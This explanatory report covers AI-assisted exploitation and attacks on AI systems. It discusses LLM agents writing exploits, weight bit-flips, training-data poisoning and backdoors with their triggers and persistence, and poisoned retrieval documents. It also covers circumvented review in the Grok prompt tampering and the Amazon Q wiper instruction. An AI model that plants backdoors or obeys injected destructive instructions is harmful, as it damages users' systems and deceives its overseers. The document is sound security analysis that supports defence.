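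*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang et al., 2024) is an early comparison of how an AI agent performs with and without a description of the flaw. One-day vulnerabilities are public, but the target's owner has not yet repaired them. The researchers gave a GPT-4 agent access to software with 15 such vulnerabilities, found in websites, Python packages and software that runs programs in isolated environments. Sometimes they also gave it the flaw's description from a public vulnerability database. Such a description usually names the affected product and versions and the type of programming mistake, often in a few sentences.

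The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when it had their descriptions, but only one without them. According to ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*, the agent without descriptions identified the correct flaw in a third of the cases (five), but could exploit only one of those.

The last result suggests that the descriptions did more than show the agent where to look. If finding the flaw had been the only difficulty, the agent should have exploited about four of the five it found. The descriptions may also have told it how each flaw worked, although five cases are too few to be sure. Alternatively, because the agent could search the web, a description might have led it to instructions that someone else had already published. ITPro reports that the agent also exploited a flaw published after GPT-4's training data ended. The agent could not have remembered that flaw from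 training, but it could still have found instructions online.

GPT-4 was the only model in the study that exploited any of the flaws. GPT-3.5 and the open-source models failed on every flaw even with the description, so the description was useless to an attacker without the ability to apply it. The researchers couldn't test the leading models from Anthropic and Google.

Later work weakened the conclusion that agents need a description of a flaw to exploit it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a follow-up in which teams of agents that shared information exploited previously unknown flaws. The image flaw behind OpenAI's forum falls somewhere between a described flaw and an unknown one. A fix was public but unlabelled, so Opus 4.8 had to recognise its importance without a description.

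### Known flaws in harder targets

More recent benchmarks use much harder targets. The security company Bugcrowd launched ExploitBench in May 2026 with researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far a model gets with each flaw, from early signs of a fault to running any code the attacker chooses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached the highest level on 21 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two.

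People sometimes gave Mythos hints, so its score doesn't show what it could do alone. David Brumley of Bugcrowd, who presented the results, also warned against extending them to other software. Chrome is unusually large and security experts have examined it for years, so a model that fails on Chrome might still succeed on an ordinary web application.

A larger benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks based on real flaws in popular software, including V8 and the core of Linux. Simon Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* quotes its researchers, who report that Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (about 17%), GPT-5.5 solved 120 (about 13%) and GPT-5.4 solved 54 (about 6%). Every other combination of model and agent software solved fewer than 15 tasks.

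GPT-5.5 came much closer to Mythos here than it did on ExploitBench, so the gap between two models depends heavily on the targets. These percentages are much lower than GPT-4's 87% in 2024, but that doesn't mean agents have become worse. Fang and colleagues chose only 15 flaws that they could reproduce, many of them in software far simpler than a browser.

### When the attacker already has an exploit

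A working exploit contains much more information than a description of the weakness, and it can still fail on a new target. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites, fixed two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that together let an attacker run code on a web server. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that some of the maintainers had known about the underlying fault for two years but saw no immediate cause for concern. They didn't realise what someone could do with it.

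According to the same article, an attacker must know the exact version and build of PHP on the server. After the announcement, many administrators stopped their servers from reporting the version number. This forces an attacker to make more attempts, but it doesn't repair the fault, and the attacker can still try the most common versions. Hiding the version number probably protects an unusual installation more than a common one.

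Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* tested how much work remains for someone who starts with a complete exploit. It gave five AI models the same working exploit, which they had to adapt to an isolated copy of a website running MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia.

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Broke into the target in 3 hours 28 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Broke into the target in 6 hours 10 minutes |
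| GLM 5.3 | Ran code on a local copy, but not on the target after more than 20 hours |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Did not complete the first step |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Did not complete the first step |

The first step was to make the server reveal part of its memory. Like the first attack on OpenAI's forum, GLM 5.3 succeeded on a copy but failed on the real target. The test gives only one result for each model, so the difference between three hours and six may mean little. It is more informative that two models succeeded and three failed, especially because anyone can download the three that failed.

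An open challenge gave similar evidence about people. A developer put an unpatched PHP server online on 24 October and offered bitcoin to anyone who could break into it. Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server* reports that the server lasted about 19 hours, and that donations had by then raised the prize from about $500 to $2,000. The winner got the server to disclose memory addresses and used them to prepare the final attack. This happened four days after PHP's maintainers released the patch, so an administrator who waited a week to install it was taking a real risk.

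Hacktron found no convincing public evidence of successful large-scale attacks by 26 October, despite extensive scanning and many attempts. This is hard to reconcile with the Tom's Hardware headline that the exploit "ravages servers". Hacktron suggests that this is because the exploit must be adapted to each server, the most capable models are harder for criminals to use, and stolen code and customer data are difficult to turn into money. The last reason concerns the fourth condition for using a weakness, an effect that matters to the attacker, since a criminal who breaks into a server may find nothing there worth the risk of prison.

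### How much skill AI assistance replaces

In July 2025, AI models still needed a lot of help from someone who already knew a fair amount about writing exploits. The security company Forescout tested 50 models on finding flaws and writing exploits. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* reports that 66% failed the easier exploit-writing task and 93% failed the harder one. Even the successful models needed users to interpret errors and steer them towards a method that might work.

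By April 2026 the help had become less technical. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, a researcher asked Claude Opus to attack the outdated version of Chrome inside the chat program Discord. The work took a week, $2,283 in fees and about 20 hours of the researcher's time. He says he never explained how to write an exploit or used the debugging tools himself. He noticed when the model was going in circles, ended sessions that had stalled and suggested other directions.

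That may be harder than it sounds. The researcher's company had published working exploits for the same kind of program in 2022, so he had a good idea of what progress looked like. A beginner might have abandoned the right approach or paid for another week of the wrong one. To attack Discord's users, he would also have needed a separate flaw in Discord's website to deliver the exploit.

A single researcher, Jaiswal, has since used this kind of help to attack PostHog, a company that sells software for analysing how people use websites. He describes the attack in *Breaking into PostHog*. He could read PostHog's code, and a scan showed that the company ran a browser without one of its usual protections. He had Claude write an exploit for a known browser flaw. He didn't know what type of processor the servers used, so he guessed the most likely one.

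Claude Opus 4.6 got the exploit working in Jaiswal's own test environment but got stuck on PostHog's servers, where a memory location differed. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 while he was working, and he used it to get in after what he calls "plenty of back-and-forth". The whole attack took about 36 hours and gave him access to a production database and several passwords. PostHog found out because Jaiswal pasted some stolen credentials into a draft report on GitHub, whose automatic scanner alerted the company.

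People and the model divided the work in a similar way in the OpenAI intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* reports that the model worked out how to trigger the overflow and produced the malicious picture, while people uploaded it and carried out the later steps. People also chose the forum as a target, suspected that its sign-in system might lead to other systems, and decided to look at a neglected image library. These decisions required experience of how companies connect their systems, and the accounts give no sign that the model made them.

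Even so, the attack on OpenAI and Discourse took people only a few hours and an agent a few days, according to Hacktron passages quoted by TechRadar. The wider project, which attacked the same library at other companies including Slack and Meta, took three researchers two months and less than $3,000 in model fees. They adapted the exploit to each company within a day or two. As far as they know, only Shopify noticed, although they sent thousands of images and repeatedly crashed the companies' image processors.

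NDTV Profit's *Researchers Used Anthropic's Claude To Hack Into OpenAI* quotes Hacktron's conclusion that AI is "turning more of this scarce expertise into compute". Hacktron sells security testing and now has a partnership with OpenAI, so it benefits when companies worry about such attacks. Its claim still fits the examples, at least for the narrow skill of turning a memory fault into an exploit. But everyone who succeeded already worked in security or had related skills, so the examples don't show that a complete beginner could do the same.

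Attackers also need a model that will help them. Hacktron used a version of Claude with fewer restrictions on this kind of work, which Anthropic provides to qualified security practitioners. According to the security company ThreatDown, cited in Mint, people sell illicit access to such accounts for as little as $800. Anthropic and OpenAI can close those accounts and trace some of the activity, which they can't do with a model that someone has downloaded. Hacktron's PHP test suggests that downloadable models are, for now, less capable of the hardest steps.

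### A flaw that needed access to a repository

In some attacks, the exploit is simple but getting input to the weak part is hard. OpenAI fixed such a flaw in Codex in December 2025 and January 2026. When a user gives Codex a task, it copies the user's code into a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. Programmers often keep several versions of their code, called branches, each with its own name. Codex's software put the branch name into a command without ensuring that the computer would treat it only as a name.

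An attacker could therefore put a command in a branch name, and the container would run it. The command could copy the temporary token that Codex used to access GitHub and send it to the attacker. The attacker didn't need to know anything about the model or cause it to make a mistake. Programmers have made this kind of error for decades, and security testers routinely look for it.

But the attacker had to get the branch into a repository that someone else would open with Codex. A stranger can usually read a public project's code but can't add a branch to it, and can't see a private project at all. Employees, contractors and trusted contributors were therefore best placed to use the flaw. They already had some access, but the token could give them more, because its default permissions were broad and the victim might have access to repositories that the attacker did not.

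On 23 December 2025, OpenAI made its first fix to the handling of commands. It fixed the handling of branch names on 22 January 2026, and on 30 January it made further fixes and limited what the GitHub token could access. Limiting the token would reduce the damage from a similar mistake elsewhere in Codex.

### An attack that must alter the victim's memory

The grey-box bit-flip attack requires much more unusual access. A computer stores each of a model's weights as a row of zeros and ones, called bits, and changing a single bit can change the weight greatly. For example, in an 8-bit format that allows negative numbers, the number 5 is 00000101. Changing the first bit gives 10000101, which is −123. Most single-bit changes to a large model have no noticeable effect, so the attacker has to find the few that do.

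Earlier methods searched for them with the victim's exact weights, gradients, and data from the victim's task. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, replace all three with a published model of the same architecture and any public text. The attacker first looks for the layer that changes the spread of the numbers passing through it the most:

Δσ = |σ(output of the layer) − σ(input to the layer)|

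Here *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers vary. In Meta's Llama 2 7B, this was the second layer. The attacker then gives every weight in that layer a score, its size multiplied by the overall size of the inputs it receives:

score = |weight| × size of its inputs

A weight of 0.5 that receives inputs of size 10 scores 5, while a weight of 2 that receives inputs of size 1 scores 2, so the smaller weight ranks first. The attacker takes the highest-scoring weights, flips the most significant bit of each one in turn on the private copy, and records the first change that best serves the attack's goal, which may be to make the model useless or to make it always give the same answer.

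This search also takes fewer computing resources. Almalky and colleagues estimate that calculating gradients for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 68 gigabytes of memory, and say their method needs between an eighth and a tenth as much memory as the earlier ones. The attacker searches only once, because the vulnerable positions stay the same after a company trains the model further for its own purpose.

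The attacker may need to know more than the model's architecture. If a hospital adapts a published Llama model, its weights stay fairly close to the originals, so an attacker who has the published model already knows a good deal about the hospital's version. If another developer trained a model with the same architecture from scratch, its most important weights might be in different places. An attacker is therefore best placed when they know which published model the victim started from.

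None of this alters the victim's model. To do that, Almalky and colleagues rely on methods such as Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain parts of a computer's memory so rapidly that electrical interference changes nearby bits. The attacker must run a program on hardware that shares memory with the victim's model and work out where the chosen weights are stored. The researchers cite earlier attacks that accomplish these steps. Sending the model questions isn't enough, because it doesn't let a customer choose which parts of memory the server reads.

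In the example of the appliance company, the outsider and the customer could learn which published model the support assistant uses and prepare the whole list of bits at home, but they couldn't run a program on the company's servers. The contributor's library already runs there, but a contributor willing to put hostile code in it would have little reason to bother with individual bits. The library already handles customers' attachments, and copying those would be much easier.

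## How much of the training data must one person control?

The bit-flip attack changes a finished model, so the attacker needs a program running on the right machine. A data poisoner can work without reading the training set and may need only a web page that the developer's software later collects. The poisoner must still get enough examples into the set, and recent experiments have changed researchers' view of how many are enough.

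### How examples become a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text. When it gives the actual next token a low probability, the training program adjusts the weights to make that token more likely in the same context. Suppose someone puts 300 pages online in which nonsense always follows an invented product code. A model trained on these pages predicts them better if it learns that nonsense follows the code. Billions of ordinary pages do little to weaken this association, because none of them contains the code.

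The developer's tests don't contain the trigger either, so the finished model seems normal. Anyone who knows the trigger can type it into a chat window and get nonsense. To affect someone else's conversation, the poisoner can put the trigger in a web page the model will read, or choose a trigger the victim is likely to type anyway. An employee who can edit the training code or the weights has more direct ways to plant a backdoor.

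### Buying a place in a dataset

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change part of the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how an outsider could gain that ability. Many image datasets are too large, or too risky under copyright law, to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

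At 2023 prices, one person could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05%. They would have needed no inside knowledge because the list of image addresses was public, but they couldn't have changed the captions. Researchers bought a few expired domains for each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that a malicious owner could have poisoned.

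They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. A second attack made a safety filter flag a harmless picture more than 90% of the time.

Wikipedia was open to a different attack. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and the program that made them copied articles in a known order at a steady speed. An attacker could predict when it would reach an article, usually to within half an hour, and edit the article just before then. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be attacked this way. Their estimate ignores bans and limits on editing speed, which one person would run into long before editing that many articles.

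The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. After their warning, six datasets began to publish a hash of each image, a digital fingerprint that shows whether the file has changed. Checking hashes also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

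### The fixed-count experiment

Researchers used to measure the poisoning of language models as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than the percentage. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

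The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained three models for each combination.

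Each poisoned document began with a passage of normal text, followed by the trigger and then a long run of random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

perplexity = e^(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*th of *N* tokens, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. Gibberish has a very high perplexity because each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50.

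The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which did not noticeably protect them.

The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other behaviours. One backdoor made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The researchers also planted a German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work more than 80% of the time, whether the training set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

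Nobody has fully explained why the number of poisoned examples matters so much. Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the extra clean text in their training data. They also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned text, because poisoned examples were less effective when packed into the same update.

### Why a count is worse news than a percentage

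The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. If an attacker instead needed a fixed share *r* of a training set with *T* tokens, the number of documents would be

*n* = *rT* / 1,680

The table applies this to the four model sizes, with *r* at 0.1%, and adds a hypothetical training set of 10 trillion tokens.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
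|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Hypothetical | 10 trillion | 0.000004% | 6 million |

If an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, developers could protect themselves by collecting more of it, because few individuals could write six million documents and get them all collected. If the attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, a larger training set doesn't help developers and may even help the attacker, since a developer who collects more of the web is more likely to collect any particular page. The last row goes far beyond anything the experiment tested, however, and the number needed could stop being constant before that point.

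Percentages do seem to matter for an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a poisoned model's perplexity on clean text exceeds that of a matching clean model. They found that the relative increase, Δ, roughly follows

Δ ≈ *Cε*ᵃ

where *ε* is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. If a dataset grows tenfold while the number of poisoned documents stays the same, *ε* falls tenfold. The damage would then fall tenfold if *a* were 1, and a hundredfold if *a* were 2. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. A secret trigger probably escapes this dilution because clean text never contradicts it, whereas clean text constantly corrects a model that has become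 worse at ordinary English.

### Harder behaviours and later training

Gibberish is one of the easiest things to teach a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result doesn't show that an attacker could plant a complex behaviour such as stealing data, or that the attack would work on the most advanced models, which are much larger. Before release, developers also train a model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which could erase a backdoor.

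Souly and colleagues tested how later training affected their German backdoors, using German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a similar procedure brought the rate close to zero on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behavior. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does could only hope that the usual training happens to counter it.

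A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. The simulated attacker could add documents to the web text but knew nothing about the model's design, the later training or the format of the agent's conversations. All the later training used clean data.

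The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the harmful command. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7% of prompts if the trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that might occur in a user's own request, and on 10.5% if it was a rare string hidden in pasted material. The agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tasks, so a test of their abilities would not have revealed the problem.

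Documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose worked much better than sample conversations showing an agent following it. With the file-path trigger, sample conversations succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose teaches the model the rule as a fact, which it can still use after later training has changed its conversational style. Larger models were also more vulnerable. The success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest, although all three were trained on the same amount of text.

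This experiment supports the fixed-count result by showing that a backdoor can survive ordinary later training, but weakens it because the harder behaviour seems to need far more than 250 documents. A share of 0.1% meant about 500,000 of the team's fairly short documents. In a separate series with the rare string, a run with that share succeeded on 20% of prompts. A run with 50,000 documents succeeded on 0.8%, and one with 2,500 succeeded on 1.4%. The difference between the last two is probably noise, since each amount was tested only once. Even a 1.4% success rate could matter to a company with a million users, but an attacker would need a lot of luck to hit one particular victim.

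### Getting past the filters

In all these language-model experiments, the researchers added the poisoned text directly to the training set. A real outsider has to get it past the developer's software for collecting and cleaning text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds of doing this by posting comments on other people's websites. They used saved copies of pages rather than posting on live sites.

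About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had a comment section. The software that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments then passed the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page would succeed was therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set. If they tried only pages with comment sections, they would need about 6,300 (250 divided by the product of 0.719 and 0.055). One person could post to that many pages with a program, but the estimate ignores sites that block automated posting, and other developers' filters may be stricter.

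These numbers can't be combined with the 250-document result with much confidence, because the planted text was different. Graf and colleagues planted comments of about 38 words in natural English, while the 250 documents contained long runs of gibberish. A quality filter may well remove a page of gibberish. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In one test, this rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

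Later training on clean data can weaken the effect of planted false claims. Graf and colleagues trained models on data in which 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned with comments favouring one company over its rival. A 1.3-billion-parameter model then chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but the difference fell to 2.6 points after training on clean conversations. Larger models lost more of the effect in this study, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of it. The two teams planted very different things, since Graf's planted a mild preference and Hu's a specific response to a trigger. Neither tested a model close to the size of a leading commercial one.

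Poisoned training examples are hard to filter out when the trigger is an ordinary word. *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models* (2026) tested this with models that handle both pictures and text. A standard filter scores each example by how unusual it is and discards the outliers, but the scores of poisoned and clean examples largely overlapped.

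Filters can also use a document's source. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or giving less weight to pages where strangers can post. Either would make this attack harder even if nobody recognised the poisoned text, but would also discard a lot of honest conversation.

### Can the poisoner tell whether it worked?

A poisoner can test a new model in a minute by typing the trigger, but the model may come out a year after they planted the documents. If nothing happens, they can't tell whether the developer never collected the pages, a filter removed them, or later training erased the backdoor. If the developer publishes its training data, the poisoner can check whether it includes the documents. Otherwise, the poisoner would sensibly plant far more documents than the experiments required, which also makes it more likely that somebody will notice.

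Even people who control the training data can't be sure that a trigger they plant will work. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, planted harmless triggers meant to make a model change language. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports success rates of up to 99% for such triggers, but also says the released models did not respond reliably in early tests, perhaps because the training data contained too few examples.

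The developer can look for backdoors in the finished model, with the advantage of being able to read its weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that finds part of the trigger without running the model or knowing that a backdoor exists. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in a test on two small models. It failed on all 16 backdoors whose maker had adapted to the method by not training the layers it examines and filling them with misleading numbers.

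That attacker controlled the training process. Someone who only posts documents online can't choose which layers the developer trains, so the method might work better against them than the second result suggests. But Khilar tested backdoors added to an existing model by fine-tuning, and a trigger learned among billions of web pages may leave a fainter trace.

### Poisoning what an assistant looks up

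Many assistants, like the appliance company's, add passages from a collection of documents to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The software usually turns each passage and the user's question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are most similar to the question's. If one of those passages is false, the model may repeat it, even though nobody has changed the model's weights.

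*ToxicRAG* (2026) considers an attacker who can add one document for each question they want to corrupt. The software has to retrieve the document, and the model then has to believe it:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(believed, if retrieved)

If a false repair instruction had a 60% chance of appearing among the retrieved passages and the model accepted it in half of those cases, the attack would work 30% of the time. An attacker can raise the chance of retrieval by copying the wording of the likely question into the document, and the chance of acceptance by claiming that other sources are out of date. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares documents built this way with plain false statements, which the software retrieves only if they happen to resemble the question.

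The attacker has to guess what people will ask, which is easy if the company sells ovens. They don't need to know which model the company uses, although knowing how the search ranks passages would help. A poisoned document can keep working for a long time because, as *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes, it can affect many queries and sessions. The survey also describes defences that filter the retrieved passages before they reach the model.

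For the appliance company's support assistant, the two kinds of poisoning require quite different access:

| | Poisoning the model's training data | Poisoning the retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must reach | Public pages that the vendor may collect | A manual, note or record that the assistant searches |
| How much material | About 250 documents for the simplest backdoor tested, and probably many more for a harder one | Possibly one document for each question |
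| When it takes effect | After the vendor trains a new model and the company installs it | The next time the software retrieves the document |
| Who is affected | Every company that uses the model | This company's customers |
| How to remove it | Train the model further or replace it | Correct or delete the document |

Anyone can attempt the first kind, because the outsider, the customer, the contributor and the employee can all post comments on websites, but none of them knows whether the vendor will collect those comments. The customer would have a much better chance if the company fine-tuned the model on its own support conversations, because messages typed in the chat window could then become part of the training examples. The customer would also have to influence the replies, which the assistant would normally write.

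For the second kind, the company decides who has access. The outsider and the customer can't edit the repair manuals, but they could still get text into the collection if the software saves old emails and chats for the assistant to search. A company might well do this to help the assistant answer repeated questions. If the company also used the contributor's library to convert the manuals, the library could alter text before it entered the collection.

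The employee who maintains the internal notes on refunds is best placed to exploit the assistant. That employee could change a limit from $50 to $500 without knowing anything about language models, and the assistant might quote the new figure to customers the same afternoon. If a colleague noticed, the employee could say it was a typing mistake, since a real one could look the same.

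## Can code review find a weakness that one person has planted?

An employee who raises a refund limit from $50 to $500 is relying on nobody checking the edit before customers see it. To prevent this, companies use code review, in which someone other than the author examines a change before it takes effect. Reviewers can check plain text as well as code, including a system prompt or a list of refund limits.

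Programmers keep code in a repository, which also stores a record of each change, called a commit. On GitHub, someone without permission to alter the main copy can open a pull request, a proposal that shows the lines they want to add or remove. A reviewer reads those lines, asks for corrections, and accepts or rejects the proposal. Build software then turns the accepted code into the program that people install.

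Code review is suited to finding honest mistakes, partly because an honest author wants the reviewer to find them. Someone planting a weakness writes the change in a way the reviewer is likely to accept, and can spend weeks on code that the reviewer reads in ten minutes. The reviewer also has to trust that every change comes to them and that the finished program contains exactly what they read.

A harmful change can therefore take effect because a reviewer read it and missed the harm, or because no reviewer saw it, in which case more careful reading would not have helped.

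### Grok's system prompt

The AI company xAI, founded by Elon Musk, runs a chatbot called Grok on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok briefly answered users' questions about sports, software or pictures of scenery, then added remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa (Fortune, 2025).

In a 15 May statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the day before, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented", so reviewers never saw the change.

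The person needed permission to edit the prompt, or a way to get it, but no knowledge of Grok's weights or training. xAI didn't name anyone or explain how they avoided review. It promised to ensure that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review", which suggests that an employee made the change and that at least one employee could deploy a new prompt alone. Grok told a user that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but this isn't evidence, because a chatbot has no independent information about who edited its instructions.

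Users noticed quickly because the remarks appeared in public and had nothing to do with their questions. An instruction that affected only questions about one small company might have lasted for months.

Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change. The company also promised to add checks on prompt edits, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish the system prompts on GitHub. Only the added checks would stop someone from avoiding review. Monitoring and publication help people notice a bad prompt after it has taken effect.

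In February 2025, users outside xAI found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation (Fortune, 2025). Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, blamed a recent hire from OpenAI and said the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out.

This kind of public review works only if the published prompt is the one in use. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic replies, and xAI blamed them partly on a line in the system prompt. Willison noticed that the line was missing from xAI's published prompt history, and attributed the gap to xAI updating that history by hand. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to an "upstream code path" had changed how the bot behaved. Someone who read only the published prompts could not have found that update.

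### The Amazon Q extension

Amazon Q is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Programmers can install it as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a program for writing code. In July 2025, AWS released a version of the extension containing an instruction for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The person who claimed responsibility said they had simply submitted a pull request, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) dates the request to 13 July and the release, version 1.84.0, to 17 July.

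Anyone on GitHub could propose a change to the extension, but a stranger could not accept one. The attacker got around this restriction through AWS's build service, CodeBuild. It can automatically build and test a pull request, which runs a stranger's code before anyone has approved it. CodeBuild also holds an access token for the repository, and AWS (2025) explains that the stranger's code could extract this token from the build environment's memory.

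AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) acknowledges that the token had more permissions than it should have had. The attacker used it to commit the malicious instruction directly, and an automated process included the commit in the next release. Rejecting the original pull request would have been too late if the build had already run. The instruction was to put a computer in a "near-factory state" and was written in plain English, so a reviewer would probably have noticed it.

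The instruction did no damage. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains that the added code ran when a user started the extension, but a syntax error stopped it from calling the assistant. The hacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning. Whether or not that is true, AWS's review process did not protect the users. The extension had more than 964,000 installations, though this figure doesn't show how many people had the affected version.

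AWS learned of the change from security researchers. It cancelled the token, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a replacement. It also made CodeBuild's memory harder to read, but warned that code under test can still reach anything the build environment can reach. It therefore advised customers not to build strangers' pull requests automatically and to remove write permission from build tokens wherever possible.

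The security company Wiz found that a related mistake remained in four other AWS repositories, and AWS disclosed it in *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026). Their filters were supposed to allow automatic builds only for trusted accounts, but did not require the whole account number to match. If 12345 were a trusted number, for example, such a filter would also accept 9123456. Wiz showed that it could commit code to one of the repositories. AWS corrected the filters within 48 hours and checked its other public repositories for the same mistake.

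### The xz backdoor

The person who planted a backdoor in xz, a free program for compressing files, had far more access and spent more than two years getting it. On several versions of Linux, the program that lets administrators log in to remote servers loads xz's library, so a backdoor in that library could let a stranger run commands on the server. The xz contributor was in the same position as the developer whose library handles attachments for the appliance company, although xz is not an AI program.

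*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless improvement in October 2021 and then kept doing useful work. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, had little time for it. Accounts that appear nowhere else on the internet complained that he was slow and urged him to hand over control. By the end of 2022 Tan could commit changes directly, and made a release in March 2023.

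In February 2024, Tan added files that looked like test data for the compression program but contained most of the backdoor. Such projects often keep deliberately damaged compressed files to check that the program handles them safely. The project's documentation already said that many of these files were handmade and had no readable source. A reviewer could see that Tan had added the files but could not tell what they contained by reading them.

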